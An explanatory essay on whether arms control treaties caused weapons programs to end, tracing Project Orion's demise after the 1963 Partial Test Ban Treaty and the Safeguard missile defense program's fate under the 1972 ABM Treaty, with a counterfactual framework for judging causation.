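# Arms Control Treaties as a Cause of Ending Weapons Programs

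## What it means for a treaty to end a weapons program

An arms control treaty is a binding agreement between states to ban, limit or destroy weapons, or to ban activities needed to make them. Several large weapons programs have ended within a few years of such a treaty. That timing alone does not show that the treaty ended them, though people often conclude that it did. This matters beyond the study of history because analysts now use the record of arms control to judge whether states could agree to restrain artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, does this with cases ranging from ancient bans on poison to Cold War treaties.

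Project Orion, one of two American programs often discussed in this context, was a plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear bombs exploding behind it. A group at the General Atomic company in San Diego began work on it in 1958. Orion was not a weapon, but from 1960 the Air Force paid for it and had to justify it as a military project. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT), which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Orion ended in January 1965.

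Safeguard was a system for destroying incoming nuclear missiles with nuclear-armed interceptor missiles. President Nixon announced it in March 1969, with a plan for up to twelve sites. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited both countries' anti-ballistic missile systems. Only one Safeguard site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, went into service. It became fully operational in the autumn of 1975, and the Army ended its mission the following February.

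Orion ended seventeen months after the test ban was signed in 1963, and the ABM Treaty allowed the North Dakota site that the Army closed. Short accounts still usually say that the treaties killed both programs. On Orion, the National Academies' *Priorities in Space Science Enabled by Nuclear Power and Propulsion* (2006) describes the 1963 treaty as "essentially killing the program", and The Space Review, an online magazine on spaceflight, uses the same phrase. In *Death of a Project* (1965), the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked on Orion, held four groups responsible for its end, one of which was the promoters of the test ban.

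### Who can stop a program

Termination means that work on a program, or its operation, stops. It can happen through an order, a loss of funds, or the destruction of what the program built, depending on how far the program has progressed.

A weapons program normally moves from study to development, construction and operation. In the Pentagon's version of this sequence, described in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, officials first analyze possible solutions, then develop the technology through prototypes and preliminary designs. A decision called Milestone B formally starts the program and commits substantial funding to engineering. Production, deployment and upkeep follow. The Pentagon's terms for these stages came after Orion and Safeguard. They may not last, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) reports that both the executive branch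 and Congress have been trying to reform the system.

Orion never got past the early stages. Dyson lists physics experiments, component tests, design studies and theory, at a cost of $10 million over seven years. Safeguard became operational, and Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, puts its cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, an Army command history, counts 450 soldiers, 170 Army civilians and 1,300 contractors at the site when routine operation began. Closing an operating site means sending people home and taking missiles out of the ground, whereas a sponsor can end a study just by not renewing a contract.

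In the United States the president can overrule the rest of the executive branch, either to start a weapons program or to stop one. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, refused for years to deploy missile defenses, but President Johnson overruled him in 1967. The result was Sentinel, the limited system that preceded Safeguard. The defense secretary can also halt a program directly. McNamara stopped the B-70 bomber and the Dyna-Soar orbital plane before they reached their most expensive stages, and Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, halted Sentinel on 6 February 1969, less than three weeks after Nixon took office.

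Congress influences weapons programs through funding, and it can cut off a program's money far more easily than it can force a program on an unwilling executive. In August 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on a vote that could have stopped the Safeguard missile defense program, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie to save it. The Senate later declined to endorse much beyond the first two sites. Spinardi notes that earlier in the 1960s, Congress typically voted funds for missile defense that the administration then left unused.

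A weapons program can also end without a prohibition, when a sponsoring agency loses interest. The Defense Department's research agency dropped Orion in 1960, and the Air Force took it over. In 1964 the Air Force announced that it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined.

### From signature to stop-work order

A treaty also has stages, which the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) describes for the United States. The president chooses and instructs the negotiators. Signature ends negotiation but does not usually bring a treaty into force. The president then sends the text to the Senate, and he can ratify the treaty, or declare the country's consent to be bound, only if two-thirds of the senators present approve. (People often say that the Senate ratifies treaties, as the U.S. Army's *SMDC History* does when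 it reports the 88 to 2 vote on the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972.) A treaty between two states usually enters into force when they exchange their instruments of ratification, and a treaty among many when enough of them have deposited theirs.

The pace of treaty-making varies considerably. The test ban entered into force just over two months after signature. The ABM Treaty was signed two and a half years after talks began in November 1969.

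States can also leave a treaty, and many treaties include terms for withdrawal. The US Constitution does not specify who may withdraw the United States from a treaty. Presidents have ended treaties after a resolution of Congress or action by the Senate, with approval afterwards, and on their own. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect in 2002.

A treaty doesn't stop a weapons program until somebody at home gives an order or cuts a budget. It is a promise between governments, and the people who build weapons follow their employers, commanders and contracts. In American law, some treaty provisions are "self-executing", meaning they take effect as domestic law without further legislation. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that other provisions bind the United States toward other countries but create no obligations that American courts can enforce until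 Congress passes a law. Even a self-executing ban on a weapon would need an official to cancel the contract. The executive branch has the main responsibility for carrying out treaties, and both houses of Congress must pass any legislation or funding a treaty requires through the ordinary process.

A government can order work on a weapon to stop before a treaty legally requires it. According to nuclearabms.info, an enthusiasts' site and therefore a weaker source, all construction at the second Safeguard site, in Montana, stopped in May 1972. The United States signed the ABM Treaty that month, but the Senate did not vote on it until August. If the date is right, American officials themselves decided to halt the work before the treaty bound the United States, though the treaty may well have been their reason.

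Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from the historical record that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether it succeeds. They argue that states hold back mostly because they expect rivals to answer a violation in kind, and that a formal text helps by clarifying what each side expects of the other. On that view, whether officials order a program ended depends much more on what they think the other side will do than on the force of law.

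### Three ways a treaty can matter

A treaty can forbid a program or forbid something the program needs. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty didn't mention spacecraft, but it banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which Project Orion's spacecraft needed for propulsion.

A treaty can instead leave a program legal but make it less useful. The ABM Treaty permitted the Grand Forks site but left it as a stand-alone site that could no longer serve as the first part of a national system.

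A treaty can also record a decision that governments have already taken. A 1974 protocol to the ABM Treaty cut the number of sites each side was allowed from two to one, although neither had more than one at the time. Spinardi describes it as "formalising the de facto situation".

What a treaty regulates affects how it can end a weapons program. CNAS sorts arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Nonproliferation agreements try to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans such as the one on land mines prohibit development, production and stockpiling. Limitation treaties let states build up to a set number, and other agreements restrict only how armies use a weapon in war. A rule about wartime use does not restrict development or production. Weapons under a numerical cap stay legal, and the state that owns them has to decide whether they are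 still worth paying for.

A treaty can also affect a single program in more than one way. The ABM Treaty ruled out most of Safeguard's twelve-site plan and reduced the value of the site that remained. Whether it "killed Safeguard" is therefore at least two questions, one about the sites the Army never finished and one about the site it did finish.

### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test is whether the program would still have ended when it did if the treaty had not existed. The timing matters because nearly every weapons program ends eventually. A treaty that brought the end forward by five years made a difference, even if the program would have ended anyway. Nobody can rerun history without the treaty, but four kinds of evidence can help answer the question.

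The most direct evidence is the order that stopped the work, together with the reasons it states. The closure of the Grand Forks site is well documented. Lang traces it from Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's instruction in the summer of 1973 to plan for reduced operation, through votes in both Houses, to the appropriations bill that closed the site, which President Ford signed on 9 February 1976. The mission ended the next day. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, though. Laird's official reason for halting Sentinel in 1969 was to await a review of strategic programs, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the purpose was to "pull the teeth of public criticism". A treaty can also be a convenient reason to give, since it lets an official drop a failing project without admitting that it failed.

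Timing is easier to establish than to interpret. If work stops within days of a signature, the treaty is the most obvious explanation, and a long gap weakens that explanation. But governments budget by the year, so a decision to stop may take many months to have a visible effect. A treaty can also affect a program before it is signed. During the ABM Treaty talks, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, asked the administration to keep the second phase of Safeguard at the research stage. The administration ignored him. If it had agreed, the prospect of a treaty would have slowed the program, but a comparison of dates would not have shown the effect.

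A treaty explains less about why a program ended if a sponsor had already refused money or set a closing date before the treaty. The order of events also depends on which agreement is being tested. Schlesinger's 1973 instruction came before the 1974 protocol, so the finished protocol cannot have prompted it. But the instruction came a year after the ABM Treaty, and the date alone doesn't show whether that treaty influenced it.

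The ABM Treaty and its protocol allowed the Soviet Union and the United States one site each. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* reports that Moscow's system still exists, although its effectiveness is doubtful. The American site closed within months because of its operating costs. Since Moscow's system survived under the same limits, the limits alone did not force a permitted site to close. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet system guarded a capital and the American one a field of missiles, and the two governments set their budgets very differently. Similar programs also ended without a treaty. McNamara stopped the B-70 and Dyna-Soar on his own side's initiative, and Dyson thought the Defense Department saw Orion as another Air Force extravaganza of the same sort.

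The evidence that a treaty ended a weapons program can be hard to interpret, as an invented example shows. Suppose the United States is developing Halyard, a set of ground-based lasers that can blind satellites. In its fifth year, with the first site under construction, auditors find that the cost has doubled, and Congress cuts the budget by a third. That September, the United States and a rival sign a treaty that bans testing lasers against satellites. The following February, the defense secretary cancels Halyard, citing both the cost and the treaty. The rival keeps its own lasers and says they only track satellites.

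The case for crediting the treaty is that the cancellation order mentions it, the cancellation came five months after the signing, and Halyard had survived the budget cut. But the order also mentions cost, the first full budget after the audit came in February, and the rival kept its lasers under the same treaty. The rival's lasers do not settle the question, because the treaty may have been weak, or the rival may have wanted its lasers more or had a design that needed no further tests.

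The most useful document would be a draft budget from the summer before the signing. If it funded Halyard for three more years, the treaty probably ended the program. If it already gave Halyard no money, the treaty recorded a decision that had already been made. But the draft might show a program that was in trouble and not yet cancelled, in which case the answer depends on how the cost and the treaty combined. If the secretary would have kept Halyard under either pressure alone, it took both to end the program, and the test counts each as a cause. If either alone would have ended Halyard, the test oddly counts neither as a cause, because the program would still have ended without one of them. It is then sensible to say that Halyard had two sufficient reasons to end. Dyson's account of Orion raises the same difficulty, since it describes four groups that each opposed or neglected the project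 for their own reasons.

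## The test ban and the end of Project Orion

The Partial Test Ban Treaty outlawed the explosions that would have driven Orion, but work on the project continued for another seventeen months. It could continue because most of the development did not require a nuclear explosion in the open, and the work that did would have come last.

### How the ship would have flown

An Orion ship would have carried many small nuclear bombs and thrown them out behind it at about one a second. Each bomb would have contained inert material, which the explosion would turn into a jet of very hot gas aimed back at the ship. The jet would hit a wide steel plate, called the pusher, and shock absorbers would soften the blow for the crew. Day and Nance (1965), in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*, put the temperature at the plate at about 120,000 kelvin.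 The heat would last only about a ten-thousandth of a second, too briefly to soak into the metal, and a film of oil would protect the surface. Nance (1964), in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion*, compared this to flicking a hot coal off a rug into the fireplace, which doesn't burn the finger if done quickly.

Ordinary rockets have no such escape from heat. Dyson gave the limits in 1965. Gas leaves a chemical rocket at no more than about 4 kilometers per second. A nuclear rocket, which heats its gas in a reactor, can reach about 8. Those speeds matter because a rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later. Each time a mission's total change of speed grows by one exhaust speed, the starting weight grows about threefold. (The exact multiplier is 2.718, the base of natural logarithms.)

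Suppose a ship must weigh 100 tons, engine included, at the end of a round trip to Mars, and its speed changes along the way total 16 kilometers per second. Its starting weight roughly triples for each multiple of the exhaust speed in that total. A chemical rocket's exhaust speed is about 4 kilometers per second, so the ship must start at 81 times its final weight, or 8,100 tons. With a nuclear rocket, whose exhaust speed is about 8 kilometers per second, it must start at 9 times its final weight, or 900 tons. The cautious estimate of Orion's effective exhaust speed was about 18 kilometers per second, more than the total for the whole trip, so the ship could start at about 260 tons.

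Detailed designs gave Orion a smaller lead, partly because its engine alone weighed 91 tons and the nuclear rocket could drop a stage after each burn. *Orion Space Propulsion* (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965) includes a Mars mission that Woodcock, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, calculated in detail. Eight men would be away for 450 days, and four of them would spend 20 days on the surface. The Orion ship would weigh 367 tons in Earth orbit, against 833 tons for a nuclear rocket. Woodcock called the difference "not decisive", since the nuclear rocket was well along in development and Orion was still a concept. In a year when the planets were less favorably placed, the Orion ship would weigh 472 tons and the nuclear rocket 2,600 tons. Orion's advantage was greater for the harder mission, but in 1965 nobody had approved either one.

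Of the 367 tons, 191 were bombs. At 100 to 200 kilograms each, that meant about 950 to 1,900 nuclear explosions for a single trip, each as strong as 100 to 700 tons of TNT. In Woodcock's plan, all the bombs would have exploded in space, because the ship would start its engine in orbit. Until 1963, the designers had considered only ships that began setting off bombs during the ascent. Underground explosions can be used to test a bomb or a steel plate, but not to propel a ship.

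### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the treaty, as given in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, prohibits each party from carrying out a nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It prohibits explosions anywhere else, which in practice means underground, only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the party's own borders.

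The treaty's ban on "any other nuclear explosion" covered Orion. In a report to President Kennedy quoted in the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, acting secretary of state George Ball wrote that the phrase included peaceful explosions because, without additional controls, it is difficult to tell them from weapon tests. Orion illustrates this difficulty. Its first designers had designed bombs at Los Alamos, and they used methods developed for weapons to work out how Orion's bombs would behave. If Soviet observers had detected a series of small American nuclear explosions in orbit, they would have had only the American government's word that the explosions were propelling a spacecraft.

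The United States and Britain would have preferred to ban underground tests as well, but the obstacle was inspection. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The West therefore wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government said they would be spies. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 on-site inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviets withdrew their support for any inspections in November 1961. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three.

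Daley describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not as the results of a calculation. The two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, so a compromise at five might not have produced a treaty. In any case, Khrushchev withdrew his offer in Moscow on 15 July 1963. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on that meeting quotes the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, who saw "no use arguing point". He and the British delegate, Lord Hailsham, said they would accept a ban in three environments without inspection, as a first step toward a full ban.

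That decision still allowed the weapons laboratories and Orion's engineers to test underground. A treaty that banned underground tests and provided for five inspections a year would have hurt Orion earlier and much more.

### The exception that Washington traded away

The American and British draft of the treaty contained an exception for peaceful explosions. On 17 July the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the Western side to drop it, along with an article on withdrawal from the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* reports his argument that the agreement already left underground explosions legal, including peaceful ones, and that a second gap would lower the treaty's value in the eyes of the public.

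Harriman cared more about the withdrawal article because he feared that the Senate might reject a treaty without one. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17* records his offer. He believed that the United States could give up peaceful uses if Gromyko accepted withdrawal.

Washington approved this trade in an instruction of 16 July, which is summarized in a note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, and expected that an amendment might restore peaceful uses later. If the exception disappeared entirely, Harriman was to make clear that the ban covered peaceful explosions in the forbidden environments. The American government therefore knew that it was giving up peaceful explosions in the air and in space, and thought a right to leave the treaty was worth more.

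The peaceful program the delegation had in mind was Project Plowshare, a plan to use nuclear explosions for work such as digging harbors and freeing natural gas from rock. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, the delegation proposed to seek a rule that amendments would need only a simple majority that included all the original parties, to make it easier to change the treaty for Plowshare later. Harriman raised peaceful uses again on 22 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*, but the final treaty has no exception for them.

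It is less clear whether anyone tried to exempt Orion. Orion Drive's *Legality of Project Orion*, an unsourced page on an enthusiasts' site, says that the Air Force and other supporters hoped for an exception for peaceful explosions or for space travel. That may be true, but Dyson, who knew people on both sides, thought that most of those who worked for the treaty had never heard of Orion, so it seems unlikely that they spent time bargaining over it.

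After August 1963 an Orion ship could fly legally only if the parties amended the treaty, which required Soviet and British consent, or if the United States withdrew on three months' notice. Senator Fulbright told the Senate, in a debate that the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reproduces, that the treaty did not affect the use of nuclear weapons in war. Perhaps a military Orion could have claimed that exemption once a war began, but nobody would have built one without first flying it in peacetime.

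### Seven years of reluctant sponsors

The mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett described a bomb-driven vehicle at Los Alamos in 1955. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Theodore Taylor of General Atomic turned the idea into a practical proposal. His group needed government money, and in 1958 the only plausible source was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Kantrowitz (2002), in *Project Orion*, puts ARPA's first contribution at $1 million, for a feasibility study. The first contract allowed the group to make peaceful exploration of the planets its main goal. Early on, the group also used five charges of TNT to drive a model weighing about 300 pounds to a height of about 200 feet.

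NASA was founded soon afterwards and took over much of ARPA's civilian space work, while the Air Force took the military part. Neither wanted Orion. Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion* dates NASA's first refusal to 10 February 1960 and a second to September 1961. Kantrowitz quotes NASA's stated reason, that "it would be extremely difficult to divert funds from nearer-term projects". No treaty yet restricted nuclear explosions in space.

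The Air Force, which took over the project from ARPA in 1960, could by law pay only for work that met a direct military requirement, and exploring Mars did not. The engineering stayed the same, but the annual funding request now had to describe a weapon or something like one. Lieutenant Colonel John Burke's part of the 1965 paper by Nance and colleagues gives an idea of the military case for Orion. He described a command ship that would wait in a silo for a Soviet attack, and a fleet of about 20 armed ships in deep space, each with a crew of 20 or more. He added that these were not necessarily the views of the Air Force or the Defense Department.

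Each year the Air Force asked for money to expand Orion, and McNamara and his research chief, Harold Brown, refused. Dyson thought they were right to see the military uses as "either spurious or positively undesirable". McNamara and Brown told the Air Force to find a partner in NASA if it wanted the project for non-military reasons. Orion therefore continued on small contracts and could not move on to full-scale hardware. Dyson put the total cost at $10 million and other accounts put it at about $11 million, which is roughly a million and a half dollars a year in either case.

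NASA's attitude softened in 1963. Its Office of Manned Space Flight had begun to worry about what would follow the Apollo moon landings, and the Marshall center gave General Atomic a small contract to study missions to the planets. Orion Drive dates the contract to July 1963, the same month as the Moscow talks. On 5 August the three governments signed the test ban.

The NASA study continued despite the treaty. It led the designers to the smaller ship that would start from orbit, and General Atomic issued its report in September 1964, thirteen months after the signing. According to Orion Drive, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun also wrote a report that year recommending Orion to NASA. In October 1964 Nance, by then the project's director, persuaded the government to declassify Orion's basic technical facts, which allowed the first public discussion of them. In a paper that month, he acknowledged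 "these days of the nuclear test-ban treaties" and asked why anyone was still interested. He gave only technical reasons, that nuclear explosives are the most compact source of energy known and that exploding them in pulses gets around the heat limit. He didn't explain how a ship could fly without breaking the treaty.

By then the Air Force had tired of paying for a project that could not grow, and Orion's future depended on whether NASA would contribute. NASA's leaders decided not to in December 1964 and announced their decision in January 1965. Orion Drive quotes Burke's explanation that month: "without NASA support the DOD and Air Force will not continue the program." General Atomic stopped research in February, except for work on records and a final report, and the Air Force formally closed the project on 30 June.

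### Dyson's two verdicts

Dyson's *Death of a Project* appeared in *Science* in July 1965, days after that formal closure. In his history of the project, Dyson gave the treaty one sentence, writing that after the signing, nuclear explosions "became more than ever politically questionable". He named the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban and the scientific community as responsible for the project's end, and he gave each a respectable motive.

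The Defense Department was trying to stop the Air Force from spending heavily on doubtful ideas. NASA's leaders wanted to keep the space program popular, and any official who thought about Orion would picture a shipload of bombs going off at once over Florida. Dyson thought engineers could easily make such an accident impossible, but nobody could remove the fear of it. The treaty's promoters included the president's science advisers, who were trying to keep the arms race out of space and knew Orion as an Air Force project for military operations in space. Scientists mostly thought instruments mattered more than engines, and a researcher who had just been refused half a million dollars by NASA for a telescope was unlikely to campaign for a propulsion system costing billions.

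Decades later, Dyson told the story differently. He told Retro Report, a documentary news organization, that he had testified in the Senate for the treaty, which "meant death to Orion". He had given a fuller account in 1998, in Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*. He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he plotted the number of nuclear tests per year since 1945 and found that it doubled about every three years. Each test raised two new questions, each of which needed another test. Only a ban would stop the growth, so he chose the ban and gave up Orion.

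Dyson's 1965 article is better evidence than his later interviews for why the work stopped in January of that year. He wrote it within months and traced the refusals through particular agencies. However, he had worked on the project and regretted its end, and he was guessing at some of the motives he described. Nothing in the later interviews contradicts his sequence of events. They are about his own decision in 1963, so he had little reason to mention that one of the two things he was choosing between was already in trouble.

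The later verdict is good evidence for a narrower claim, that somebody who knew Orion's physics thoroughly understood before the Senate voted that the treaty would keep the ship from flying. The two verdicts are consistent if "Orion" means the spacecraft in one, which the treaty made illegal to fly, and the research contract in the other, which ended when the Air Force and NASA stopped paying for it.

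### Would the project have ended without the treaty?

The development plan that Day and Nance published in May 1965 shows how much of the engineers' work the treaty ruled out. The plan has four phases. The first two would develop the parts of the engine, using conventional explosives to imitate the blows on the pusher and underground nuclear explosions to test the bombs. About 100 of the underground explosions would measure how consistently the bombs performed. In the third phase, a complete engine on a test stand would undergo one conventional explosion a second. Only the fourth phase needed nuclear explosions in space, first in short flights above 120 kilometers and then in orbit. The orbital tests alone would have required fourteen Saturn V launches and 6,400 bombs.

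Under this plan the treaty would have blocked the fourth phase and left the other three legal, provided that the underground explosions stayed contained. Day and Nance do not mention the treaty. They may have arranged the work around it, but the same order also made financial sense, since it put off the largest spending until the ground tests had shown that the engine worked. In 1965 Orion was still in the first phase, so the treaty had not yet prevented any test that the engineers were ready to carry out. It did, however, end high-altitude weapon tests after 1963, and these had given the project useful data by chance. In 1962 one of these tests, the American Starfish shot, had behaved in an unexpected way, and the project's computer model of exploding bombs reproduced the result closely.

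Project Orion had little support even before the treaty. By the end of 1961, ARPA had dropped it and NASA had refused it twice. McNamara then turned down each request to expand it, and no agency had a mission that required it. Without the treaty, the Air Force would still have been paying for a project that the Defense Department would not expand, and it would probably still have demanded that NASA share the cost.

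It is uncertain how NASA would have answered. In 1963 and 1964 it was showing more interest than ever before, and its leaders had to decide whether to adopt a project whose final product was now illegal. The ban was an obvious reason to say no, even if nobody wrote it down. However, the reasons Dyson attributed to NASA's leaders, the search for political support and the fear of a spectacular accident, did not depend on a treaty. Woodcock's paper of March 1965 lists six main operational problems with Orion, including fallout, artificial radiation belts and the launching of plutonium from Florida, but not the test ban. Woodcock was an engineer and did not make NASA's policy, so this shows only that the treaty did not dominate the technical discussion.

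Fallout complicates the counterfactual test, because it lay behind both the treaty and the resistance to Orion. The National Security Archive (2003) describes the test ban as an answer to fallout from nuclear tests. Orion had the same problem on a smaller scale. Kantrowitz reports that Dyson lost his enthusiasm in 1959, after estimating that each mission might cause about one additional cancer in the world's population. In his 1998 interview, Dyson recalled that the risk had at first seemed acceptable compared with coal mining or traffic, but that persuading the public would be the major obstacle. Woodcock calculated that a ship could avoid most of the harm to the Earth's surroundings if an ordinary nuclear rocket first carried it 100,000 kilometers away, though this would add about 60 percent to the starting weight. If the treaty had failed in the Senate, the public would have feared fallout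 just as much, and Orion would still have needed either the additional rocket or a major effort to persuade the public.

Project Orion would probably have ended at about the same time without the treaty. A NASA memorandum from December 1964 naming the treaty as the deciding reason would change that judgment, if one were found. The claim that the treaty "killed" Orion is stronger if it means that the treaty prevented its revival. A new sponsor in 1970 would have had to find the money and then persuade either Moscow to amend the treaty or a president to leave it. But the lack of any mission that needed Orion may have been enough to prevent a revival even without the treaty.

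### What happened to Plowshare and weapons testing

The same treaty applied to two other American activities that used nuclear explosions, and both outlasted Orion. Plowshare was more like Orion because its purposes were also peaceful. It had to give up some of its aims, since an explosion that digs a harbor throws up radioactive dust that may cross a border, which the treaty forbids. But an explosion deep in gas-bearing rock can stay contained, and Plowshare continued experiments of that kind until the last one, in Colorado in 1973.

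Weapons testing adapted much more easily. Weapons scientists mainly needed to know how a bomb behaves, and instruments around a deep shaft could measure much of that. They could no longer study the effects of nuclear explosions at high altitude, as they had with Starfish, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on designing and testing new warheads underground for more than 25 years after the treaty.

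| | What it needed from a nuclear explosion | What the treaty left open | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons testing | Measurements of how a bomb behaves | Most tests, underground | Continued for decades |
| Plowshare | Moving earth or breaking rock | Contained explosions underground | Continued into the 1970s |
| Orion | Thrust in air or space | Tests of parts, but no flight | Ended in January 1965 |

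The comparison suggests that banning a method does little damage to a program that can get the same result another way, and much more to one that depends on the method. It does not show that such a ban always ends the dependent program. Orion's engineers could do years of development work without the explosions the treaty banned, but they could not fly the spacecraft without them, so the treaty left the project legal but took away its purpose.

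But the three activities also differed in political support, and in the same order. Both superpowers considered weapons testing essential and were ready to pay to move it underground. The American delegation in Moscow asked for terms that would help Plowshare. Orion had a few million dollars in funding and an unwilling sponsor. With only three cases, it is hard to separate the effect of having a substitute from the effect of strong political support. The two are also connected, because a government with a strong interest in an activity will try to negotiate a treaty that leaves room for it.

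The exemption for underground tests came out of negotiation, and it probably made the 1963 treaty possible. Khrushchev would not accept inspectors, and the West would not give up underground tests without them. A treaty that left out underground tests could pass quickly, and it still kept most new fallout out of the air. In August the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed their concerns but still supported ratification, according to the U.S. State Department's *August 1963*. They probably would not have supported a ban on all tests without inspections.

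Governments have never fully closed the gap. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including the underground tests that Orion's engineers had planned to use, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still lists it as not in force. Dyson had supported the 1963 treaty because he wanted to stop the number of tests from growing, and he later thought it had not gone far enough.

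## How the ABM Treaty stopped missile defense construction

The ABM Treaty affected one part of Safeguard much faster than the test ban affected Orion, whose engineers kept working for seventeen months after the ban was signed. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and the next day builders in Montana stopped work on the second Safeguard site. The treaty's effect on the ten sites where construction hadn't started is harder to judge, because Congress might never have funded them.

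### Two radars and two interceptors

Each complete Safeguard site had two kinds of radar. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar looked for warheads coming over the North Pole, and the Missile Site Radar then tracked them and guided interceptors toward them. *A “Museum of Government Folly”* (Hallsell, 2025) describes two layers of interceptors. Spartan missiles would meet the warheads above the atmosphere, and short-range Sprint missiles would attack any that got through.

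According to the Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *1975-2025* (2025), the Spartan carried a 5-megaton nuclear warhead meant to detonate at an altitude of about 300 miles and destroy its target with X-rays or blast. The Sprint's warhead had a yield in the low kilotons.

The second layer was also meant to deal with decoys. An attacker can release balloons and other light objects along with a warhead, and in space a radar may not distinguish them from it. The atmosphere slows the light objects and burns them up, which exposes the warhead. By then the warhead is close to its target, so the defender needs an interceptor that can launch late and still reach the warhead in time.

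Nixon's full plan had twelve sites. All would have had a Missile Site Radar and both interceptors, and eight would also have had the long-range radar. Four sites were next to fields of Minuteman intercontinental missiles, in North Dakota, Montana, Wyoming and Missouri. The other eight sites, including one at Washington, D.C., would have extended the defense to the rest of the country. *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* (Lang, 2017) lists three official missions: protecting the missile force from a Soviet attack, protecting the population from a small Chinese attack, and stopping accidental launches. *Missile Defense* (Schwartz, 1997) gives the expected cost as $10.3 billion, including operations. The first phase covered only two of the missile fields, around the Grand Forks base in North Dakota and the Malmstrom base in Montana.

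### Building something to trade

Safeguard nearly failed in the Senate in August 1969. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* reports that Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, first proposed to ban all research and deployment for Safeguard, and lost by 89 votes to 11. The program's other opponents then persuaded her to offer a version that would stop Safeguard but allow research on different missile defenses. The Senate split 50 to 50 on that amendment, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. On the same day, the Senate rejected an amendment by Senator Philip Hart that allowed research but barred deployment, by 49 to 51 according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

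The technical case for Safeguard soon got worse. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) collects declassified government papers on the program. In January 1970, a panel of the president's science advisers reported that Safeguard would only slightly increase the number of Minuteman missiles that survived a Soviet attack. Laurence Lynn, a Kissinger aide who supported the program, warned that critics could accuse the White House of "proceeding with a virtually worthless system". In April, officials from Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told Lynn that they also had deep misgivings, partly because the radars could not tell warheads from balloons.

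Kissinger wanted spending on the Safeguard missile defense system to continue, partly because it would help him in the coming arms talks. The United States wanted to limit the Soviet Union's growing force of intercontinental missiles, and *Nixon and Arms Control* reports that Nixon and Kissinger saw Safeguard as the way to get those limits. If Congress cancelled the system before a deal was reached, the Soviet Union would get what it wanted without giving anything up. A senator who thought Safeguard would not work could therefore vote for it until the talks were over.

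An upcoming negotiation can keep a weapons program going. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had asked to keep the second phase at the research stage because he thought committing to build more would make it harder to agree on limits.

The argument for funding Safeguard also depended on the Soviet Union not accepting limits too soon. In April 1970, the American delegation offered to limit each country to a defense of its capital. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. But the Soviet delegation was interested. Laird and one of Kissinger's aides then worried that the news would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress, because senators would have less reason to fund sites in Montana or Missouri if the Soviet Union was ready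 to settle for one site around each capital. Nixon and Kissinger spent much of the next two years backing away from their offer, at one point proposing three sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union.

### What the treaty allowed

The final text of the ABM Treaty, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, banned any defense of a country's whole territory and any "base" for such a defense. It allowed each side two defended areas, one centered on its capital and one containing silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could have a radius of up to 150 kilometers and hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not merge into a regional defense.

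The treaty limited radars in much more detail. A country with large radars across its territory could later build a national defense fairly quickly by adding interceptors, so limiting interceptors alone was not enough. Around the capital, a party could put its radars in no more than six complexes, each up to 3 kilometers across. In the missile field, it could have two large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, and 18 smaller ones. The negotiators measured a radar's "potential" by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square meters. Safeguard's Missile Site Radar counted as three million by this measure. The parties also had to place any new early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward.

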